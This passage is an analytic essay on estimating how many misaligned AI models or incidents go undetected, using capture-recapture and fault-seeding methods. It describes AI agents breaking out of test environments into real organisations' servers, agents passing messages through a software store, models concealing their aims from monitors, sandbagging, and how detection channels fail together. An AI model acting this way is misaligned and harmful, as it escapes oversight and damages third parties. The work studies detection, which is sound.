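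If every vulnerability had been equally detectable and the ten models had missed them independently, the chance of all ten missing a given one would be the product of their miss rates, about 1 in 2,900. The expected number missed by every model would be 0.03, and the expected number found by every model would be 0.2. The actual numbers were 11 and 21. As with the separately written programs that Knight and Leveson tested, much of the agreement arises because some cases are harder than others. Nine of the 11 vulnerabilities that every model missed were in programs written in C, and 18 of the 21 that every model found were in JavaScript or PHP.

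Simecek and colleagues also compared running different models with rerunning the same one. One pass from each of the four leading models found 68 vulnerabilities on average, and four passes of the best model found 65. Rerunning a single model is a poor way to estimate what it misses. On average, one pass found 68 percent of what the same model found in four. If all the vulnerabilities a model could find were equally easy for it, that ratio would imply that four passes had found 99 percent of them, yet no model found more than 68 percent of the 95.

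The benchmark was also easier than a real search. The models were told which files to examine, and an AI-based analyser had already found all 95 vulnerabilities. The test therefore excluded flaws that no such analyser can find, so the true share that all ten models would miss is probably higher than 11 in 95.

Different models do not always find the same bugs, even when they are given the right files to search. *Mythos* is a model from Anthropic, and *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three other models the files containing six bugs publicly linked to Mythos. GPT-5.5 found two of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Six bugs are too few for an estimate, and the low rate is ambiguous in the same way as RAND's. Mythos may be better at finding bugs, or its users may have searched longer and with better supporting software.

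False alarms from AI models complicate the count further. Bagnall remarks that Samba's invalid reports are all "invalid in their own ways", so they add to the number of apparent flaws with only one finder and inflate any estimate made before someone checks them. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five configurations of Claude models five times each on ten small programs and compared the results with those of their company's rule-based scanner. Of the 158 findings that the scanner had also reported, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that it had not reported, 80 appeared in only one run and 24 in two. Chao's formula, with the extra factor for five runs, gives an estimate of at least 107 more findings still to come, but nobody knows how many would be real vulnerabilities.

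Agreement between runs does not prove that a finding is real. In one program, all 25 runs reported that an attacker could tamper with a database query, but the function printed the query without running it. In another, all 25 reported a similar flaw that the scanner had missed, and Tal and colleagues think this one is probably real.

For several years, each Linux kernel release fixed about 500 vulnerabilities. TechSpot (2026) reports that AI-detected bugs have pushed the number to nearly 2,000. Some of the increase may come from new code, but much of it probably consists of older flaws that earlier searchers missed. Data on how often those searchers found the same flaws could have helped to estimate how many their own methods could find, but not how many more a later AI model could find.

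## Whether detection channels for misaligned AI models can be independent

A developer can look for misaligned models in at least five ways. The overlap between two of these detection channels helps estimate how many cases went undetected only if the channels are close to independent, or if someone who knows them can judge how dependent they are.

Behavioural tests before release record what a model does in set situations, so they can detect only the misbehaviour that those situations provoke. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it can reveal an aim that their actions don't, provided the model has written the aim down. Interpretability researchers examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, for patterns that go with dishonesty or other unwanted traits. In principle they could identify a misaligned model before it did anything wrong, but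 they have to know which patterns indicate misalignment.

The other two channels depend on real use. Reviewers of deployment logs search records of what a model did for its users. These records are more varied than any set of tests but far too long to read in full. Outsiders, such as users, researchers and organisations that a model has harmed, may notice effects that are missing from the developer's records, but often can't tell what caused them. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an AI agent system had broken into its servers. At the time, it did not know which model was responsible.

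### Links between pairs of channels

The five channels form ten pairs, and in every pair something could link the results.

| Pair | What could link their results |
|---|---|
| Tests and written reasoning | Reviewers may read the reasoning from the same test runs, so a test that provokes nothing gives neither channel anything to find |
| Tests and interpretability | Researchers may record activations during the same tests |
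| Tests and deployment logs | Developers withhold or retrain models that fail tests, and one judge model may label both sets of records |
| Tests and outside reports | Outsiders never meet a withheld model, and published test results tell them what to look for in the others |
| Written reasoning and interpretability | Suspicious reasoning may decide which activations researchers examine |
| Written reasoning and deployment logs | Logs may include the reasoning, so both channels may use the same text |
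| Written reasoning and outside reports | A model that states its aims openly may also misbehave openly |
| Interpretability and deployment logs | Suspicious logs may decide which models researchers examine |
| Interpretability and outside reports | A serious complaint may lead the developer to examine the model |
| Deployment logs and outside reports | Complaints prompt log reviews, and conspicuous harm is easy for both channels to find |

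Most of these links enlarge the overlap, while withholding and retraining shrink it.

Detection channels catch more of the same cases than independent channels would for four main reasons: referrals from one channel to another, shared tools, shared definitions of misbehaviour, and concealment by the model. A developer can record referrals and use different tools for different channels, but it has much less control over whether a model conceals its aims.

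### What prompted the discoveries of July 2026

Referral is the easiest cause to check, because several companies have published the dates on which they discovered break-ins by AI agents.

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production servers. Hugging Face discovered the break-in through its own security monitoring, which uses a language model to help separate real threats from routine alerts, and announced it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in its research systems, which at first nothing connected with Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed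 that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the break-in.

Two companies with different records had therefore started from separate alerts and arrived at the same group of agents. This is the closest the incidents come to a true recapture, but whether it is one depends on what counts as a case. The activity that triggered OpenAI's alert was not part of the attack on Hugging Face, and some of that day's activity came from a different model. If a case is a break-in at another organisation, Hugging Face detected this one, and OpenAI reached it by investigating something else and then comparing findings with Hugging Face. If a case is a series of tests in which agents escaped their restrictions, both companies detected it separately.

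Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic started on 23 July and by the next day had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had gained access to the systems of real organisations. A count of such incidents on 22 July would have missed all three, although the records that revealed them already existed.

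This kind of referral doesn't create a false overlap, because OpenAI had not told Anthropic about any of the three cases. But it does affect which cases Anthropic was likely to find. The review looked specifically for signs that models had reached the internet from test environments (PBS, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, 2026), which is the kind of misbehaviour OpenAI had just described. It would have been less likely to find other kinds.

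The review's way of finding incidents is a good model for future comparisons. Anthropic searched a large body of records without waiting for complaints about particular runs, so its findings can be used to check how many incidents outsiders notice. The State of AI, a news site, reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion. Anthropic mentions reaching only two of the organisations, so it is unclear whether the third had noticed. Two incidents are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the same check on a hundred incidents would give a useful estimate.

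Later reports add little evidence that breaches were discovered independently. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Meta also announced in the weeks after the attack that its models had broken into real systems during testing. The timing suggests that Meta looked for such breaches because of the earlier news, but doesn't prove it. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, covers breaches that Anthropic itself had disclosed, so it doesn't count as a second detection.

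### Shared tools and judge models

Several channels use a judge model, a language model that classifies records by whether they show misbehaviour. Two channels that use the same judge model will tend to miss the same cases, much as people who search for software flaws with the same AI model tend to miss the same flaws.

Using different judge models may not be enough to make two detection channels independent. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that pieces of evidence about whether a model is aligned tend to be correlated, because AI research agents share weights and training data while human researchers share methods and biases. They are writing about AI systems that do alignment research, but judge models can also share weights and training data. They also argue that training a system to win human approval leaves the mistakes that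 people are least likely to notice. Similarly, if a developer used the findings of two channels to train its next model, the remaining misbehaviour could be mostly the kind that both channels are least likely to detect.

Research on detectors of AI-written text has measured how strong this dependence can be. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) wanted to combine several detectors to estimate how much of the web's text came from language models. They first used texts of known authorship to check whether the detectors missed the same ones.

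The two main detectors share no training data or design. The open version of Pangram learned from labelled examples of human and AI writing, while Binoculars measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. Yet the detectors' misses had a correlation of 0.27 on RAID, a benchmark with texts from many language models. The correlation was 0.26 among texts of similar length, so length does not explain it.

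Pangram 4, a commercial detector from the developer of the open version, was much less independent. It missed 36 percent of the texts the open version missed, but only 4 percent of those the open version caught. Visokay and colleagues left Pangram 4 out of their estimate because including it would have counted the same evidence twice.

These figures show how each pair would perform if used to estimate the number of AI-written texts in RAID. The open version of Pangram detected 72.0 percent of these texts and Binoculars detected 72.7 percent, which gives the following results per 1,000 texts.

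| | Open Pangram and Binoculars | Open Pangram and Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both detected | 577 | 691 |
| Only one detected | 292 | 208 |
| Neither detected | 130 | 101 |
| Estimate for neither, assuming independence | 37 | 7 |
| Dependence odds ratio | 3.5 | about 13 |

Even at a correlation of 0.27, the estimate leaves out more than two-thirds of the missed texts. With the two Pangram detectors, it leaves out more than nine-tenths.

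A lower correlation does not always mean less dependence. On another collection, 258 texts that people had written together with language models, the open version of Pangram detected 243 texts and Binoculars detected only 88, all of which were among the 243. The correlation between the two detectors was only 0.18, but that is the highest possible with detection rates so far apart. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is therefore 243 × 88 / 88, or 243, which implies that the detectors together missed nothing, although neither detected the other 15 texts.

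The detectors' false alarms, by contrast, appeared nearly independent. Visokay and colleagues ran both detectors on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, when almost none contained AI-written text. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of the same pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their mistakes were independent. Even with independent errors, applying the Lincoln-Petersen formula to the raw lists would give an estimate of about 1.8 million AI-written pages, roughly the number of pages examined. When misaligned models are rare, most flags could be false alarms, so people need to confirm each flagged case before comparing lists.

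### Shared definitions of misbehaviour

Two channels with the same narrow definition may agree closely because both leave out the same models. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, describe this risk in rules for reporting AI incidents. They wrote eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response, tested them on ten cases, and then looked for the same weaknesses in existing laws. Under California's SB 53, unauthorised removal of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The EU AI Act also requires harm in most cases. Two reporting systems based on these laws could report many of the same cases and still both omit a misaligned model that had not yet hurt anyone.

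The estimate could then be correct for the population that the laws define, but it would not cover all misaligned models.

Definitions that differ between channels cause the opposite problem. In an example from Gomez and colleagues, OpenAI's figures on psychological harm count users who show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, while Anthropic's count conversations with "disempowerment potential". These categories overlap only partly, so a list based on one would contain many cases that the other was never meant to include. The small overlap between the lists would make the estimated total too high.

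The definition also determines whether anyone records what a channel has detected. On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged activity by agents in the same type of cybersecurity test, three weeks before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. Staff traced the activity to the test and found that agents were using a software store as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. The monitoring channel detected this case in June if an alert is enough, but in July if someone must also recognise the activity as misbehaviour.

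### Concealment by the model

Detection channels can be dependent because of how people run them, as with referral, shared tools and shared definitions, or because a model conceals its aims. Such a model may behave well in tests, leave its aims out of its written reasoning and avoid conspicuous harm in use. Detection then becomes less likely in several channels at once, even if the people running them never communicate. The same effect occurs in Eckhardt and Lee's model of program failures, where some inputs are hard for every program.

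Adding more channels does not solve the problem if concealment works against all of them. Suppose half of the misaligned models misbehave openly, and each of five channels has a 60 percent chance of detecting each one. The other half conceal their aims, which reduces each channel's chance to 5 percent. All five channels would miss about 1 percent of the open models and 77 percent of the concealing ones, or 39 percent overall. An analyst who knew only the average detection probability, 32.5 percent, and assumed independence would expect the channels to miss 14 percent. A sixth channel like the others would reduce the share actually missed only from 39 to 37 percent.

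Interpretability might be an exception, since a model doesn't write its activations for a reader. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a theoretical reason for caution. It considers seven alignment techniques and seven conditions under which they might fail, because several safety measures are much less reassuring if they fail together. Ten techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if the failures always coincided.

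Three of the techniques suit current training methods well: learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and using a weaker model or person to train a stronger one. Dung and Mai concluded that these three share almost all their failure conditions. Representation engineering, which identifies and changes patterns in a model's activations, had only two of the seven failure conditions, but both also affect the other three techniques. The first is that a model learns the wrong lesson from its alignment training. The second is deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals, if this begins early in training.

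Dung and Mai's analysis is a set of reasoned judgements, not an experiment, and some of the judgements are unsettled. In iterated amplification, for example, a person repeatedly splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems to learn. Their table lists this technique as safe from deceptive alignment, but their text describes it as possibly vulnerable, so deceptive alignment affects either four or five of the seven techniques. They also set aside monitoring and safety evaluations, so they did not assess any detection channels. For detection, their work supports only the hypothesis that interpretability has fewer weaknesses than other methods but is still vulnerable to deception.

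### When one detection prevents another

The first detection can also make a second less likely. Two models took part in the Hugging Face attack, and an internal research model did most of it. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down that model's whole family, apart from one little-used version that it found and shut down on 29 July. That was a sensible response, but afterwards other channels could detect models in that family only from old records.

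Successful retraining removes the overlap between tests and log review, just as withholding a model does, because log review can't find misalignment that has already been fixed. Suppose tests detect 10 of 20 misaligned models, retraining fixes those 10, and log review then detects 5 of the other 10. No model is detected by both channels, so Chapman's formula gives an estimate of 11 × 6 / 1 − 1 = 65 misaligned models, when there were only 20.

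Retraining may also remove the signs of a misaligned aim without removing the aim itself. Dung and Mai raise this possibility for representation engineering, which could teach a model to deceive more effectively if developers use it in training. A later channel could then miss the model because its misalignment is better hidden. The overlap between channels would still be too small, but the developer would wrongly believe it had dealt with the problem.

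Positive and negative dependence can occur together. A developer might use the same judge model to review both tests and logs, which inflates the overlap between the cases they detect. The developer might also retrain every model that fails a test, which reduces the overlap. The resulting estimate could be too high or too low.

### Lists that already exist

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is one of two recent collections of incidents that might seem usable for an estimate. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, lists 44 incidents in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. It took 18 from its own evaluations, 24 from public documents and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously.

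These numbers add up to 44, so METR assigned each incident to a single source. The lack of overlap cannot be used to estimate how many incidents remain hidden, because METR does not describe any attempt to match cases between sources, and few matches would be possible anyway. An incident usually happens in one run of a model, and a run in METR's own evaluations would not normally appear in a developer's account of its internal use.

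METR also selected incidents in a way that makes a detection probability hard to define. In its own evaluations, METR judged more than 100 solutions to be cheating but included only those that seemed most interesting in a quick review. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 came from documents that Anthropic had published about three models. If each model counted as one case, those 21 incidents would be three cases.

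METR notes that none of the 44 agents took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught all of them. This is reassuring only about the incidents in the catalogue, because an agent that had erased the evidence would have been less likely to appear there. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

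The other collection comes from *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), which searched the social network X for screenshots and shared transcripts of AI conversations. Among more than 183,000 transcripts, it identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 that showed scheming, which it defines as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, or related behaviour. Multiple reports of the same incident were counted once.

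All 698 incidents come from X, so they form a single list, and measuring overlap would require a second. A developer's logs could serve as that second list, but matching incidents between the two would be difficult because Shaffer Shane and colleagues removed usernames and account numbers to protect privacy, and a screenshot may not identify the exact version of the model. Counting how many people posted each incident would not help much either, because often only one user witnesses a conversation, so further posts about it are likely to be referrals.

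Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. Growing interest in the subject therefore probably doesn't explain the whole increase. But the comparison can't show what share of incidents users notice and post. The figures 44 and 698 are best read as counts of what people found and chose to report, and neither is a capture-recapture estimate.

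### Ten models on each list

Even with two independent channels, there may be too few misaligned models for a useful estimate. Suppose each channel flags 10 models and people confirm that all of them are misaligned. The table uses Chapman's formula and the ratio-scale interval from the Norwegian example.

| Models on both lists | Distinct models found | Chapman's estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
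| 8 | 12 | 12 | 12 to 26 |
| 5 | 15 | 19 | 16 to 44 |
| 2 | 18 | 39 | 23 to 161 |

Having three fewer models in the overlap raises the estimate from 19 to 39, and chance alone can easily produce that difference. If there were 25 misaligned models and each channel independently detected 10 of them, the overlap would be 5 or more about 34 percent of the time and 2 or fewer about 10 percent of the time. A few errors in matching models between the channels could have the same effect.

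Moderate positive dependence between the channels also makes the estimate too low. With an overlap of 5 models, Chapman's formula implies that both channels missed about 4, for a total of 19. If the odds ratio was 3.5, as it was for the two differently designed text detectors, both missed about 15, and the total was 30.

Counting incidents gives larger numbers, but many incidents may not be separate. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's finding that about 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI attributes their actions to two models, and Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events. The count for this one attack therefore ranges from one to more than 17,000, depending on whether break-ins, models, agents or events are counted.

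The agents in the attack shared credentials and instructions, so discovering a few of them could lead investigators to the rest. If Hugging Face and OpenAI each listed the agents involved, the lists might have hundreds of agents in common. An estimate based on that overlap would suggest that the companies had missed almost none, even though both had detected the same single attack. An interval that treated the agents as 700 separate cases would be far too narrow.

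### Which pairs could support an estimate

The two channels most likely to be independent are a developer's search of its own records and reports from organisations that its models have harmed. They use different evidence, since the developer has transcripts of what its model did and the organisation has records from its own servers. Each can also work without the other. In July 2026, Hugging Face detected an attack before OpenAI knew of it, and Anthropic found intrusions that at least two victims had not noticed.

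For the comparison to be useful, a developer would need to search its records on a fixed schedule, not only after complaints. Both sides would also need to record when and how they discovered each incident, use different judge models, and agree on a narrow definition of an incident, such as unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. Such incidents could be matched because stolen credentials and server addresses can appear in both sets of records, as they did in July.

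Suppose that over a year the developer found 60 such incidents, outsiders found 40, and 24 were on both lists. If the two channels were independent, the estimated total would be 60 × 40 / 24, or 100. Some positive dependence is likely, because a clumsy break-in is easier for both sides to notice than a careful one. If experts on both channels put the odds ratio between 1 and 5, the total would be between 100 and 196, before allowing for chance. That range would be informative, since only 76 distinct incidents would be on record. The range would be much weaker evidence about incidents in which a model had taken care to avoid notice, because experts would have little basis for an upper limit on the odds ratio.

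Other pairs are less suitable. Pairing written reasoning with tests or logs often means reading the same runs twice, so a large overlap shows little about what both missed. Comparing tests with logs or outside reports fails when the developer withholds or retrains the models that tests flag, unless it keeps the original weights and examines them separately. Interpretability and outside reports have the fewest direct links. They would be a reasonable pair if researchers examined every model, not only those with complaints, and if outsiders could identify which model they had encountered.

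None of the ten pairs looks good enough to support an estimate of the total number of misaligned models, as opposed to incidents. A single developer is unlikely to have enough confirmed cases, and combining several developers' models would mix channels with different rules and tools. Concealment is a larger obstacle, because the number of models that are hard for both channels to detect can't be estimated from the two channels' lists. Auditing games, in which teams look for a flaw that researchers have deliberately put into a model, can test whether two channels miss the same planted cases. Without such evidence, the number of distinct confirmed misaligned models is a minimum, and the overlap between channels gives no defensible upper limit.

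## Planting known faults and misaligned models to measure detection

Software testers planted faults in programs long before anyone hid flaws in AI models to see whether auditors would find them. In both fields, the aim is to measure, without a second source, what share of cases a search finds.

Suppose a colleague plants 50 faults in a program. The testers, who don't know which faults these are, find 40 of them along with 60 real ones. They found 80 percent of the planted faults. If they also found 80 percent of the real ones, the program had 60 / 0.8, or 75, and 15 are left. Pfleeger (1998), in *Software Quality*, gives the general formula for this method, which Mills proposed in 1972:

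real faults = planted faults × real faults found / planted faults found

Estimating the number of real faults from planted ones uses the Lincoln-Petersen formula with one extra step. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report from the Polytechnic Institute of New York, explains that the planted faults take the place of the marked animals, and that the analyst subtracts them at the end. If the first list has the 50 planted faults, the second has 100 faults, and 40 faults are on both, the formula gives 50 × 100 / 40 = 125 faults in all. Subtracting the 50 planted faults leaves 75 real ones.

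The planted faults are known without a search, so the two lists cannot be linked by referral or by a shared search tool. But the estimate now depends on the planted faults being as easy to find as the real ones.

### Confidence limits

If every fault is equally easy to find, the number of planted faults among those found follows the hypergeometric distribution, the standard model for drawing from an urn without putting anything back. Let the program contain R real faults and S planted ones, and let the testers find t faults in total. The probability that exactly s of these are planted is:

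C(S, s) × C(R, t − s) / C(S + R, t)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, showed how to obtain correct confidence limits and maximum likelihood estimates from such results. They covered tests of a fixed size as well as sequential testing.

For the example above, we can try each possible value of R and reject those that make finding 40 planted faults among the 100 very unlikely. A cutoff of 2.5 percent at each end leaves values from 64 to 95, so between 4 and 35 real faults remain. Planting fewer faults widens the range. If the colleague had planted 10 faults and the testers had found 8 of them and the same 60 real faults, the estimate would still be 75, but the range would be 61 to 139.

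With small numbers, a single fault can change the estimate a lot. In an example from the 1977 report, a program has 80 real faults and 20 planted ones, and a tester finds 25 in total. If 5 of the 25 are planted, the estimate of real faults is 80, which is correct. If 6 are planted, the estimate falls to 63, and if 4 are, it rises to 105.

### If real faults are harder to find

These limits account for chance but not for any difference between planted and real faults. The table uses the same results throughout (50 faults planted, 40 of them found, and 60 real faults found) and varies only how easy the real faults are assumed to be to find.

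| Ease of finding real faults, compared with planted ones | Share of real faults found | Real faults in total | Real faults left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as easy | 100% | 60 | 0 |
| Equally easy | 80% | 75 | 15 |
| 0.75 times as easy | 60% | 100 | 40 |
| Half as easy | 40% | 150 | 90 |

If the real faults were half as easy to find, 90 are left instead of 15, far outside the interval of 4 to 35.

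*Fault-Based Testing* (Pezzè and Young, 2007) illustrates the problem with a bowl of marbles. Adding 100 black marbles and drawing a random handful is a good way to estimate how many marbles were there before. Adding steel ball bearings and pulling them out with a magnet does not help estimate the number of marbles. The chapter warns against placing much confidence in an estimate of remaining faults made by planting known faults, though it still prefers such an estimate to a guess.

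Isoda (1995), in *A criticism on the capture-and-recapture method for software reliability assurance*, argues that the method can't be used in the final phase of testing, because it is too difficult to plant enough faults equivalent to those still in the program. Earlier tests failed to find the remaining faults, so a newly made fault is likely to be easier to find.

Planting faults that match a program's original mixture can make the estimate too low after a round of testing, because the faults that remain are mostly hard to find. In a numerical example, a program has 50 easy faults, which a round of tests finds with probability 0.8, and 50 hard ones, which it finds with probability 0.1. The first round finds 45 faults on average and leaves 10 easy and 45 hard ones. Before a second round, a colleague plants 40 new faults, half easy and half hard, like the original mixture. On average, the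 second round finds 18 of the planted faults, or 45 percent, but only 12.5 of the 55 real ones, or 23 percent. The estimate is therefore 12.5 / 0.45, or about 28 real faults at the start of the second round, which is half the true number.

Pfleeger suggests basing planted faults on records from similar past projects, but notes that projects that look similar may differ in unexpected ways. Her other suggestion, comparing the findings of two test groups, avoids the need for realistic planted faults but again requires assuming that the groups find faults independently.

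### How artificial faults compare with real ones

*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* summarises an experiment that compared planted errors with real ones in 17 Pascal programs, which different people had written to do the same job. The researchers made 408 faulty versions, each with one planted error, and measured how long each ran on average before it failed. Some planted errors were extremely hard to find, and so were some of the programs' own errors. According to the summary, this supports the assumption that planted and real errors are about equally hard to find.

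The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Two groups of errors can both range from very easy to very hard to find and still differ in average difficulty, which Mills's formula depends on. In the experiment, errors of the same type also varied in how hard they were to find, and planting an error occasionally corrected an existing one.

Most later evidence comes from mutation testing, in which a program makes small changes to code and testers see how many of the changed versions, called mutants, their tests detect. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, used eight C programs. One, called Space, came from the European Space Agency and had 38 known real faults. The other seven, known as the Siemens programs, had 132 faults that people had planted by hand and tried to make realistic. The researchers created mutants by changing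 constants, swapping operators, reversing the conditions of "if" and "while" statements, and deleting statements. For each program, they then drew 5,000 random sets of 100 tests and calculated the average share of faults and mutants that a set detected.

| Program | Faults | Mutants detected | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 38 real | 75% | 77% |
| Replace | 32 planted by hand | 93% | 67% |
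| Printtokens | 7 planted by hand | 97% | 63% |
| Printtokens2 | 10 planted by hand | 99% | 93% |
| Schedule | 9 planted by hand | 96% | 66% |
| Schedule2 | 10 planted by hand | 96% | 63% |
| Tcas | 41 planted by hand | 90% | 79% |
| Totinfo | 23 planted by hand | 99% | 89% |

Planting mutants would have worked well for Space. If the program had 100 real faults, a typical set of tests would find 77 of them and 75 percent of the mutants, and dividing 77 by 0.75 gives an estimate of 103. In the Siemens programs, the mutants were easier to detect than the faults planted by hand, by 22 percentage points on average. On average, 14 percent of the available tests detected a given real fault in Space, but only 3.5 percent detected a given hand-planted fault in the Siemens programs. Andrews and colleagues conclude that mutants resemble real faults and that hand-planted faults are harder to find than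 real ones.

Part of that difference comes from how the Siemens faults were selected. The people who prepared the programs had thrown out about 38 percent of the proposed faults because too many tests detected them, and another 18 percent because they were too hard to detect. The result is therefore better evidence of how they selected faults than of what faults people can make. If real faults are easier to detect than the planted ones, the estimate will be too high. With detection rates of 67 percent for planted faults and 93 percent for real ones, a program with 100 real faults would appear to have 139.

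Andrews and colleagues had only one program with real faults, and they asked others to repeat the comparison. Just and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, used 357 real faults from five Java programs. For 73 percent of these faults, adding a test that exposed the fault also increased the number of mutants detected. The other 27 percent had no such link to the generated mutants.

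*An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs with Real Faults* (2020) found a difference in the other direction. Failed error propagation means that a fault corrupts a program's internal state, but the corruption disappears before it reaches the output, so the test passes. In tests of small units of code, this almost never happened with real faults but was much more common with mutants. In tests of whole systems, it happened with real faults much more often. How well artificial faults imitate real ones can therefore depend on the kind of test, and a detection rate from one channel may not apply to another.

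Somebody had already found every real fault used in these comparisons. People had corrected the 38 faults in Space during testing and use or discovered them in later research, and developers had fixed the 357 Java faults. The studies show that mutants can be about as hard to find as these known faults, but Mills's method needs planted faults that are as hard to find as all the real ones, including those nobody has found yet.

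### Models with a hidden flaw

Auditing games apply the same idea to AI models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model with a hidden objective to four teams that didn't know what it was, and three of them found it. That is encouraging, but with so few teams the success rate is uncertain. Even if the teams worked independently, three successes in four are consistent with a rate anywhere from 19 to 99 percent. All four teams also examined the same model, so the result shows how well different auditors do on one planted case, not what share of planted cases an auditor would find.

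Other flaws may be harder to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues tested auditors on models that deliberately underperformed, and the auditors could not reliably tell these models from harmless ones.

Games with human teams are too slow to cover many models, but AI agents can now do the auditing. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models with planted behaviours and an agent to investigate them. The 14 behaviours include flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. All 56 models started as Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, and play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4.

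The researchers planted each behaviour either by training the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or by training the model on 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed it in PRISM-4. Many of the resulting models admitted to the behaviour when asked, which a model hiding its aims would not do, so the researchers also trained the models not to confess. The milder method used only examples of good concealment, while the stronger one, KTO, also penalised confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of planting them and the two ways of preventing confessions gave 56 models.

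The investigating agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It talks to a model, writes up to 25,000 tokens (word fragments), and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model judges whether any guess is correct. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
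| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools get a model to produce text outside its usual role, where its training not to confess may have less effect. They did better than ordinary conversation only when a second model wrote a varied set of prompts for the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues found more generally that a tool can reveal good evidence and still not help, because the agent uses it too little, can't separate the evidence from noise, or doesn't turn it into a hypothesis. Measuring the tool alone can therefore greatly overstate its usefulness, so a channel's detection probability has to include whoever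 or whatever operates it.

How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered even more than the choice of tool. With the best tool, the agent succeeded on 86.6 percent of attempts with document-trained models given the milder training against confession, and 82.6 percent with those given the stronger training. The average for all 56 models was 58.0 percent, so the average for models trained on conversations must have been about 31 percent. The behaviours, the starting model and the agent were the same in both groups.

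Tools that examine or alter a model's activations did worse than the best tools that use only its text. For models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, the five activation tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. For models trained on conversations, they made almost no difference.

Suppose an auditor using the best tool finds 10 natural cases, meaning misaligned models that nobody planted. If these were as easy to find as the document-trained models, the estimated total is 10 / 0.846, or about 12. If they were as hard to find as the models trained on conversations, it is 10 / 0.314, or about 32. The benchmark doesn't show which estimate is closer to the truth. A model that acquires a bad habit from feedback on its behaviour is probably more like the second group, because it wasn't trained on thousands of reports describing the habit.

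These rates are probably higher than they would be in practice, because the benchmark tells the agent that every model has a planted behaviour and gives it ten guesses. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a model without one. A developer that wanted to estimate the total number of cases would have to mix planted models with ordinary ones and count the false alarms.

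The number of attempts also makes the results look more precise than they are. If each tool's 896 attempts were all separate cases, the margin of error around 35.5 percent would be about 3 percentage points. But the 16 attempts on the same model are not separate cases. The margin is about 13 points if each model counts as one case, and about 25 points if each behaviour does.

### When every planted case is found

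A search that finds every planted case may still miss others. If a channel detects each planted model with probability p, it detects all 20 planted models with probability p²⁰, which is 5 percent when p is 0.86. Finding 20 of 20 therefore supports a detection probability of at least 86 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

| Planted cases, all found | Detection probability is at least |
|---|---|
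| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

A single miss lowers the bound noticeably. Finding 19 of 20 supports only 78 percent.

The bound applies to cases like those planted. If a channel that passed this test had detected 30 natural cases, the 86 percent bound would imply at most about 35 cases in total. If natural cases were half as likely to be detected, the limit would be about 70. The 20 planted models also have to differ enough to count as 20 separate cases. If one training method produced all of them and left the same trace in each, finding them all may show only that the channel can detect that trace.

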